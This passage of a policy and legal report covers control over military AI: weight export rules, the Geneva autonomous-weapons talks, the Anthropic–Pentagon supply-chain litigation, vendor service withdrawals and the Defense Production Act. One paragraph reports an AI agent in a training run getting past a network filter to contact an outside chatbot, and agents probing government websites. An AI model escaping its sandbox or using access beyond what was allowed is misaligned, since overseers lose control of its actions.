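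The United States briefly tried to control weights directly. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Waybill's base model took about 3% of that computation to train, so the rule would not have covered it. The rule also excluded open-weight models, and American export rules generally do not cover published software. A licence requirement could hardly have stopped the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama, since they could download the weights. The EU's 2025 update of its dual-use list added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but no specific entry for model weights.

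A vendor-run service avoids the problem of copying because the weights stay with the vendor. But export law may then cover less, because the Commerce Department has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote computer is not in itself an export of that software. Governments that want to supervise such sales would do better to require records of use and a right to suspend the service. For weights that leave the country, a licence could name the permitted sites and require the buyer to report any retraining or change of purpose. These terms would help honest buyers keep track of what they have, though they would not stop a dishonest one.

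### What states agreed in November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. After three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument" on 5 September 2026. The elements include a description of autonomous weapons and the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

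Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the United States and Russia had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Omitting traceability matters for retrained models because investigators need it to find out which model a weapon contains and who changed it. The December 2025 draft would also have had states review modifications that significantly affected how a weapon identified, selected or engaged targets. That draft shows what negotiators were considering, but the group changed the text before adopting it.

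In den Bosch explained on the last day, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. Lookout could therefore count as an autonomous weapon if the ministry let it fire missiles without human intervention, even though it began as a fuel planner. Turkey put on record that, in its view, the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, investigators could not use the text to make a vendor open its records.

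The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a preparatory meeting a few days later, at which Austria argued that only a mandate to negotiate would settle the remaining disagreements. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States also preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

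The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" instead.

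The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, since the parties have agreed to develop an instrument for the first time, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028.

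In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might make a separate treaty elsewhere if the talks failed. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. Either kind of agreement might also not cover Lookout, because the experts' text concerns weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and Lookout only shows a commander where to look.

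## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed?

The governments that met in Geneva have not yet agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons, so a vendor that wants such limits has to negotiate them with its customer. Anthropic tried to do so with the US defense department, and in 2026 their dispute reached two federal courts. One court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic. The other, applying a different statute, let the department keep excluding the company's products. Neither court found that Anthropic had acted with malice.

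### From first use to the ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon received the Claude Gov models in March 2025 through Anthropic's partners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in its August 2026 order, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other AI companies received contracts with the same maximum value that month.

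Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Officials did not describe the policy as a supply chain risk at the time.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic that it must first accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording for three months.

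Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote on 15 January that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not questioning the department's military expertise. Anthropic also objected that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and held that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

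Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on democracies' abuse of AI, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

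Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. That evening the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Security Management reported. He added that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions. On weapons, the two sides seem to have disagreed more about who could rule out such uses in advance than about the department's plans.

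### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the defense department, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic, such as renting it an office.

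Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal staff, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department officials passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed two determinations the next day. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which protects national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received both letters on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

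The department's 180-day removal order followed on 5 March, so its deadline was 1 September. The order also extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. On the same day, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only their direct use of Claude in department contracts, a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts on opposite sides of the country. It was challenging two letters it had received from the same official on the same day, but it had to do so separately. Congress assigned review of exclusions under § 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, whereas a challenge under § 3252 starts in a district court.

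### What the two sides dispute

The most serious allegation against Anthropic is that it wanted to approve military operations. Michael claimed in his memo that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions.

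The two descriptions may refer to the same proposal. An absolute ban gives the vendor no part in an operation, because the answer is always no. A ban with exceptions allows more, but officers may have to wait for a company executive to approve one. If a base were under attack by drones and its commander wanted Claude to direct interceptors without a human choosing each target, the commander might have only minutes to get permission. Michael's objection to such a procedure was reasonable, but it applied to only two uses, and his phrase suggested a much wider role for the vendor.

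The sides also disagree about a remark on a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that news stories Anthropic put into the D.C. court's record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

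The California record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, that the operation was legal or that it was right. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government accepts that he said so. Michael's memo described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms. One question, with no attempt to stop anything, is weak evidence that the company would interfere with the next operation, though an officer might understandably be alarmed to hear that a supplier was asking about a secret one.

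A smaller disagreement is over what the department had accepted before the dispute. Anthropic asserted in its complaint that the department "had previously agreed to those same conditions", but according to the California court, it was the department's platform partners that agreed to the usage policy. The department used Claude under those limits without calling them a security risk, though it had not necessarily negotiated them.

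### The California ruling

Congress passed what is now § 3252 in 2010 because it was concerned that a global technology industry had left the department's systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

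Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She read the statute as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, a technology supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

The government argued that the quarrel had made sabotage more likely. At a hearing in March, its lawyer said Anthropic might tamper with a future update because trust had broken down, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Lin asked why questioning the department "would lead to suspicion that they might build in a kill switch". A supplier with a grievance does have a motive for sabotage that others lack, but the government never identified any attempt or plan to interfere, and it had stopped defending its original claim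 that Anthropic could access models already deployed.

The department had also skipped safeguards. Before using § 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but neither his determination nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganisation, but he did not claim that anyone had changed the regulation.

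One alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Lin said the department was free to do. The department replied that this would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other companies. Lin pointed to an ordinary procurement rule against subcontracting with companies that the government has barred. Her answer is incomplete, because that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and the standard version of Claude might count as one. But the department could have tried writing a ban on Claude into the relevant contracts, and Michael's memo did not mention the problem of Claude in other companies' products.

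#### Retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for speaking about public matters. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

The government's own statements gave Anthropic strong evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected this, noting that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model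 regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

Anthropic's speech clearly played some part, since Michael listed it among his reasons. It is harder to know what would have happened without it. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded new contract terms but did not ask Anthropic to stop criticising the department. But a dispute over military contract terms does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to give up Claude.

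Lin also relied on conduct that did not fit the stated fear. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying the department, and Michael was close to a deal the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model. By itself, Michael's email is less damaging than it looks, because an official might negotiate with a supplier he distrusts. Together with the other conduct, it suggests that the designation was partly meant to pressure Anthropic, which is not a purpose that § 3252 allows.

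#### Notice and the limits of the victory

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Except in an emergency, the government must tell an American company why it plans to label the company a security risk and bar it from contracts, and must let the company respond before doing so. Anthropic learned the factual grounds only through its lawsuit. With earlier notice, it could have corrected the mistaken belief that it could disable Claude during an operation. The risk from future versions of Claude was not urgent either, because the department decided when to install them.

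The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic but never withdrew the ban, so Lin ruled on it anyway. Anthropic won only in part. It failed to show that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it lost one administrative-law claim against five agencies, including NASA, that had taken only provisional steps.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports much of Trump's agenda. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which the ruling allowed the department to do, but not to ban Claude from agencies that do no military work.

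### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case (*Order*, 2026). The three judges, who later also decided the dispute, contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the department's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

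The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Much of their reasoning depends on a few differences in wording between the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
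| Effect on the product | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "Surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won |

The majority concluded that "any person" includes a supplier with no hostile intent. It gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, to "arrange, operate, or control", according to the petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk, RedState reports. The majority also thought that "deny" could cover keeping the government from using some of a model's abilities, according to Channel 24's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати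 Anthropic через обмеження Claude*.

Judge Katsas saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition of a supply chain risk turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The law can therefore treat a supplier that sincerely wants to prevent harm as the same risk as one that wants to cause it.

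The judge wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block work the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This fear was largely about models the department had not yet received, because Anthropic could add a restriction only in a new version, and the department wanted regular updates.

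The dispute began over two contract terms, but the majority relied heavily on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Those restrictions would have remained even if Amodei had accepted all lawful uses in February. Accepting might have restored the department's trust, but Anthropic would still have met the definition as the majority reads it.

The definition now covers a great many suppliers. For example, a company that makes army radios and locks them to approved frequencies has designed them to deny a function. The department still cannot exclude that company automatically. As National Law Review explains, Hegseth also had to find that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Those conditions are now the main limits on the power, but judges tend to defer to the secretary on questions of security.

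### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended, PJ Media reports. All three judges were appointed by Republican presidents, so the split did not follow party lines.

The rest of the definition gives her conclusion some support. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and the earlier items here are sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Openly selling a product with known limits is not much like any of these. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed which threats it had in mind.

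The majority can answer that Congress wrote § 4713 eight years after the earlier law and used broader terms, replacing "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which would be odd if every item already required malice.

This is a good argument that the government need not prove a bad motive, but a less convincing one that designing a product counts as manipulating it. A court could have dropped the malice requirement and still limited "manipulating" to changes the customer had not been told about, such as an undisclosed restriction in an update. The department would then have needed evidence that Anthropic was likely to hide something. Under the majority's reading, restrictions that the company had openly admitted were enough.

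### Can both rulings stand?

The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of § 3252. The two results are consistent as readings of the statutes, because § 3252 covers only adversaries, while the later law covers any person who manipulates a product, including a well-meaning supplier.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. majority found that the company was excluded because it refused the contract terms. The rulings differ partly because the courts were reviewing different measures. A contract dispute explains an exclusion limited to the department's own supply chain much more plausibly than it explains a ban across the whole government. But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, after the same ultimatum, so it is awkward to say that he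 had a retaliatory motive for only one of them.

They also differ over notice. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, but the agency can act first if national security makes the matter urgent, and Hegseth declared that it did. The majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because hearing from Anthropic "would not have affected the [Secretary’s] decision", as quoted in the company's petition. Five weeks earlier, in Hesai Technology's challenge to its listing as a Chinese military company, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. The urgency finding may distinguish the two cases, but it is in tension with the department's decision to keep using Claude for another six months.

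Together the rulings leave the following position.

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | The California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic | The California court found it unlawful |
| Designation under § 3252 | The California court found it unlawful |
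| Exclusion under § 4713 | Still in force |

The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. An aircraft maker can still use Claude to write manuals for its airliners, but not for work on a fighter jet contract with the department. Civilian agencies may buy Anthropic's products, although the ruling does not require them to.

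Either result could change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Its appeal of her earlier, temporary order was already before the Ninth Circuit, where both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. ruling.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that US firms now risk punishment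 for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept, because the majority's definition could apply to almost any company that sells software to a federal agency. But appeals courts rarely grant a rehearing by the full bench, even in important cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in November. If the judges deny the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

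### Who had control?

Neither court had evidence that Anthropic had ever shut down, altered or withheld a deployed model, or tried to. Anthropic and the department disagreed about what the department might do with Claude later and whether it could trust the next version. The case is therefore good evidence of how a vendor and a government bargain, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if a vendor interfered with a system in use.

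Anthropic's main power was to refuse new terms. Refusing did not stop the department from using the models it already had, or from leaving as a customer, which it did. The department also applied much stronger pressure by trying to make the refusal hurt Anthropic's other business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Those figures come from a company trying to prove its losses in court, and Harris and Cho also report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. Lin's ruling restrains the pressure on Anthropic's other business, while the D.C. ruling leaves the department free to exclude the company from the department's own work.

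The department was not entirely free either. It kept using Claude for months after calling it an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth assumed in his order that Anthropic would keep providing its services during the transition.

Integrators had little say in the dispute but still faced much of the disruption. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to redesign products to keep defence contracts and did not know what to do about work Claude had already helped produce. One of Anthropic's partners also replaced Claude in a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

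The D.C. ruling may also affect how much other vendors disclose. Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude helped establish the risk under § 4713, and its openness did not protect it. Unless a contract requires disclosure, another company could reasonably decide to say less about what its model refuses to do, which would make the model harder to test.

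## Can a vendor withdraw service, or a government compel it, in a crisis?

Satellite and cloud companies have limited or withdrawn services during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Their decisions are the closest available evidence of what happens when a vendor cuts off an AI system that soldiers are using, which Anthropic never did. Some of the facts are still disputed, and only Microsoft's decision is known to have involved AI services.

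### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Ukrainian units soon depended on it to communicate and to control drones. SpaceX sets the areas where Starlink terminals work and can change those areas remotely.

In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection while heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. According to Walter Isaacson, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend the company's coverage to the area near the Crimean coast, where it had never been on. Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage there, but Isaacson corrected this around the time of publication. Musk agrees with the corrected version. He said that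 granting the request would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war", and that US sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without the government's approval.

The correction matters legally because cutting off existing coverage might break a promise, while declining to extend it may not. The distinction made little difference to the attack, since the Ukrainians had apparently believed that coverage reached Crimea.

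In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious allegation. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had told an engineer to cut existing coverage in late September 2022 in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Soldiers lost contact with each other and with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav failed, according to a Ukrainian official. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the town within two months, so the shutdown, if it happened, only delayed the advance.

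SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had also taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones. That June, the Pentagon announced a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave Washington more influence over a service that had partly depended on donations. By February 2026, SpaceX was using the same technical control on Ukraine's behalf. It worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to admit only registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using.

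A supplier's home government can also order a withdrawal. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images distributed through a US government programme. Maxar, which supplied images to the programme, confirmed that the government had made the decision. The United States resumed its intelligence support for Ukraine about a week later.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

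On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Fifty days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

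Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. Its investigators used the company's own business records, which showed, for example, that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands. A host does not always know what its customer is doing. Microsoft ran the machines and could measure how much the ministry used them, but it acted only after journalists had explained what the storage was for.

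The withdrawal seems to have had little military effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and the unit had seven weeks to prepare before Microsoft acted. An anonymous Israeli official said that the decision did not harm the army's capabilities, though such an official would be unlikely to admit serious damage. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including work on cybersecurity.

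### The limits on suspension in Project Nimbus

Israel appears to have anticipated this problem in another contract. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud services across its government under Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion, with data centres inside the country. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported, based partly on leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they think a use breaks their terms of service, and sets financial penalties if they do.

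The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check the wording. The account is plausible, because a finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the terms would stop the companies from shutting down services under pressure from a boycott. Google has said that its usual policies apply to Nimbus and that the project is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The two accounts may be compatible, because a contract can forbid a use and also forbid the supplier from suspending the service in response. Google would then have a right to complain but no quick way to stop the use.

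Even a strict contractual ban on suspension may not keep the service running. If Google cut it off anyway, Israel could claim compensation, but its agencies would go without the service during the dispute. An American court or the American government might also order a suspension, which would force the company to break either the order or the contract. The state has some protection because the data centres are in Israel, where its police can reach the machines. But the companies may control essential software and accounts from abroad.

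| Case | Who decided | On what basis | How fast | Military effect | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Musk | No existing coverage; he also cited sanctions | During the operation | Sea drones lost contact and the attack failed | Main facts agreed |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | Unknown | During the offensive | Units reportedly lost communications | SpaceX disputes the report |
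| Satellite images for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Control of its own programme | Within days | Ukraine lost one source of images for about a week | Supplier confirmed it |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms against mass surveillance | 50 days after the first report | None, according to an Israeli official | Microsoft confirmed the withdrawal |
| Nimbus | Nobody is known to have tried to suspend it | Contract reportedly forbids suspension | Not tested | None known | Leaked documents; contract not public |

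The military effect was greatest when a supplier affected communications during an operation. Unit 8200 had time to move its data, whereas the crews steering the sea drones could not switch to another satellite network halfway to Sevastopol. Losing a military AI system could resemble either case. Officers who lost a planning model could still finish the plan, though more slowly, but staff who lost Lookout during an attack would have to sort thousands of radar tracks without it.

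### Pausing a model because it may be unsafe

SpaceX and Microsoft objected to what the customer was doing, but a vendor may also want to withdraw a model because it has found a problem with the model. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a search engine or a database. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

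It is unclear whether the pause affected the Pentagon. The wording quoted in the press contains no exemption for government customers, and "inference" would normally include answering a customer's requests. But the press mostly described a pause in training, and the "most capable models" may have been ones that OpenAI had not yet released to anyone. The episode does not prove either that a vendor switched off a military system for safety reasons or that the armed forces received an exemption.

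A pause of this kind could still affect a military deployment in future. An any-lawful-use clause would not clearly prevent it, because permission to use a model does not by itself oblige the vendor to keep the model available. A separate promise of continuous service might create that obligation.

The argument for exempting the armed forces is that a sudden stop can be dangerous. Staff who have relied on Lookout for months may be out of practice at ranking reports by hand, and an enemy might take advantage. But an exemption would leave the fault on networks where it could do the most harm. OpenAI's pause suggests a compromise, because a model without its tools can still answer questions. Lookout could keep ranking reports for an officer to read while engineers disconnected it from the software that sends warnings.

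### When the government already holds the weights

These withdrawals were all possible because the supplier or its home government controlled something the user needed at the time. A vendor that runs its model as a service has the same kind of control, but a vendor whose weights are on an isolated government network has it only if the software around the model contains a licence key that expires. Business software often has such keys, and if a ministry overlooked one, its "permanent" copy could stop working when the key expired.

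If there is no such key, the vendor can end the licence but has to ask a court to enforce the decision. A US court would probably award it money rather than order a shutdown. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a patent owner cannot stop the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, from using the invention. The owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same law makes compensation the remedy for copyright infringement, although courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

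This power is much less useful to a government that does not already have the weights. Permission to use an invention does not include a copy of the file, and a patent's published description would not let another company reproduce a model that took months to train. Threatening to use the power can work where copying is easy. In 2001, after anthrax attacks by post, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, which other manufacturers knew how to make, and Bayer roughly halved its price. The same threat would put less pressure on Anthropic because nobody outside the company can make Claude.

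Grogan claims more broadly that open-weight models have matched commercial ones for most tasks. If he is right, a government has little to fear from a vendor's withdrawal because it can install another model. But his evidence is mainly benchmark results and training costs. The Pentagon had other vendors and still needed months to remove Claude, because it also had to change the software and working habits that had developed around it.

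### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A government that lacks a model's weights or wants its next version may try to compel the vendor to supply it. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

Much of the Act's recent use has involved money rather than compulsion. Under Title III, the president can offer loans, purchase commitments and other incentives to expand production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes one such plan, to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel output. The government could also pay a willing company to train a model that another company refused to make. This would avoid most of the legal difficulties but rarely produce a model in time for a crisis that had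 already begun.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers of compulsion. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two of them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Officials use this power regularly, including for software. If a vendor's computers were overloaded, for instance, a priority order could require the vendor to answer the Pentagon's requests before those of commercial customers.

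The other power goes much further. The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. It has seldom used the power since, so courts have had few chances to define the power's limits.

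Even a valid order may be slow, while a vendor can cancel a customer's access in minutes. Commerce Department rules normally give a company 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, or 10 for the most urgent category, though officials can set much shorter periods in some emergencies. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for those responsible. Rozenshtein expects a company in Anthropic's position to obey under protest and seek a temporary court order, which can arrive within days.

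If the model ran in a government cloud, officials could order the host, rather than the vendor, to keep running it after the vendor had ended the licence. The Act also protects a company from liability for damages that result from obeying an order, so the host would have a defence if the vendor sued it for breach of contract. The Supreme Court described this protection as immunity, not indemnity, in Hercules v. United States (1996), a case about the herbicide Agent Orange. The government therefore does not promise to reimburse a company that has to pay damages despite this protection.

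#### Conditions and expiry

The president has wide discretion to invoke Title I. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists one further condition, a finding that the material is scarce and critical and that the government cannot otherwise obtain it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires this finding for control over a material's general distribution in the marketplace, so an order for one customer's service might not need it. Scarcity is also hard to apply to AI, because a vendor can copy a finished model at almost no cost, but the computers that run it are often in short supply.

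Most of the Act is temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, it has done so at least 53 times, but let the powers lapse in October and November 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap law that extended several expiring programmes, including defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). An August draft of the law's provisions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass a longer package or another short extension for the programmes that expire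 then.

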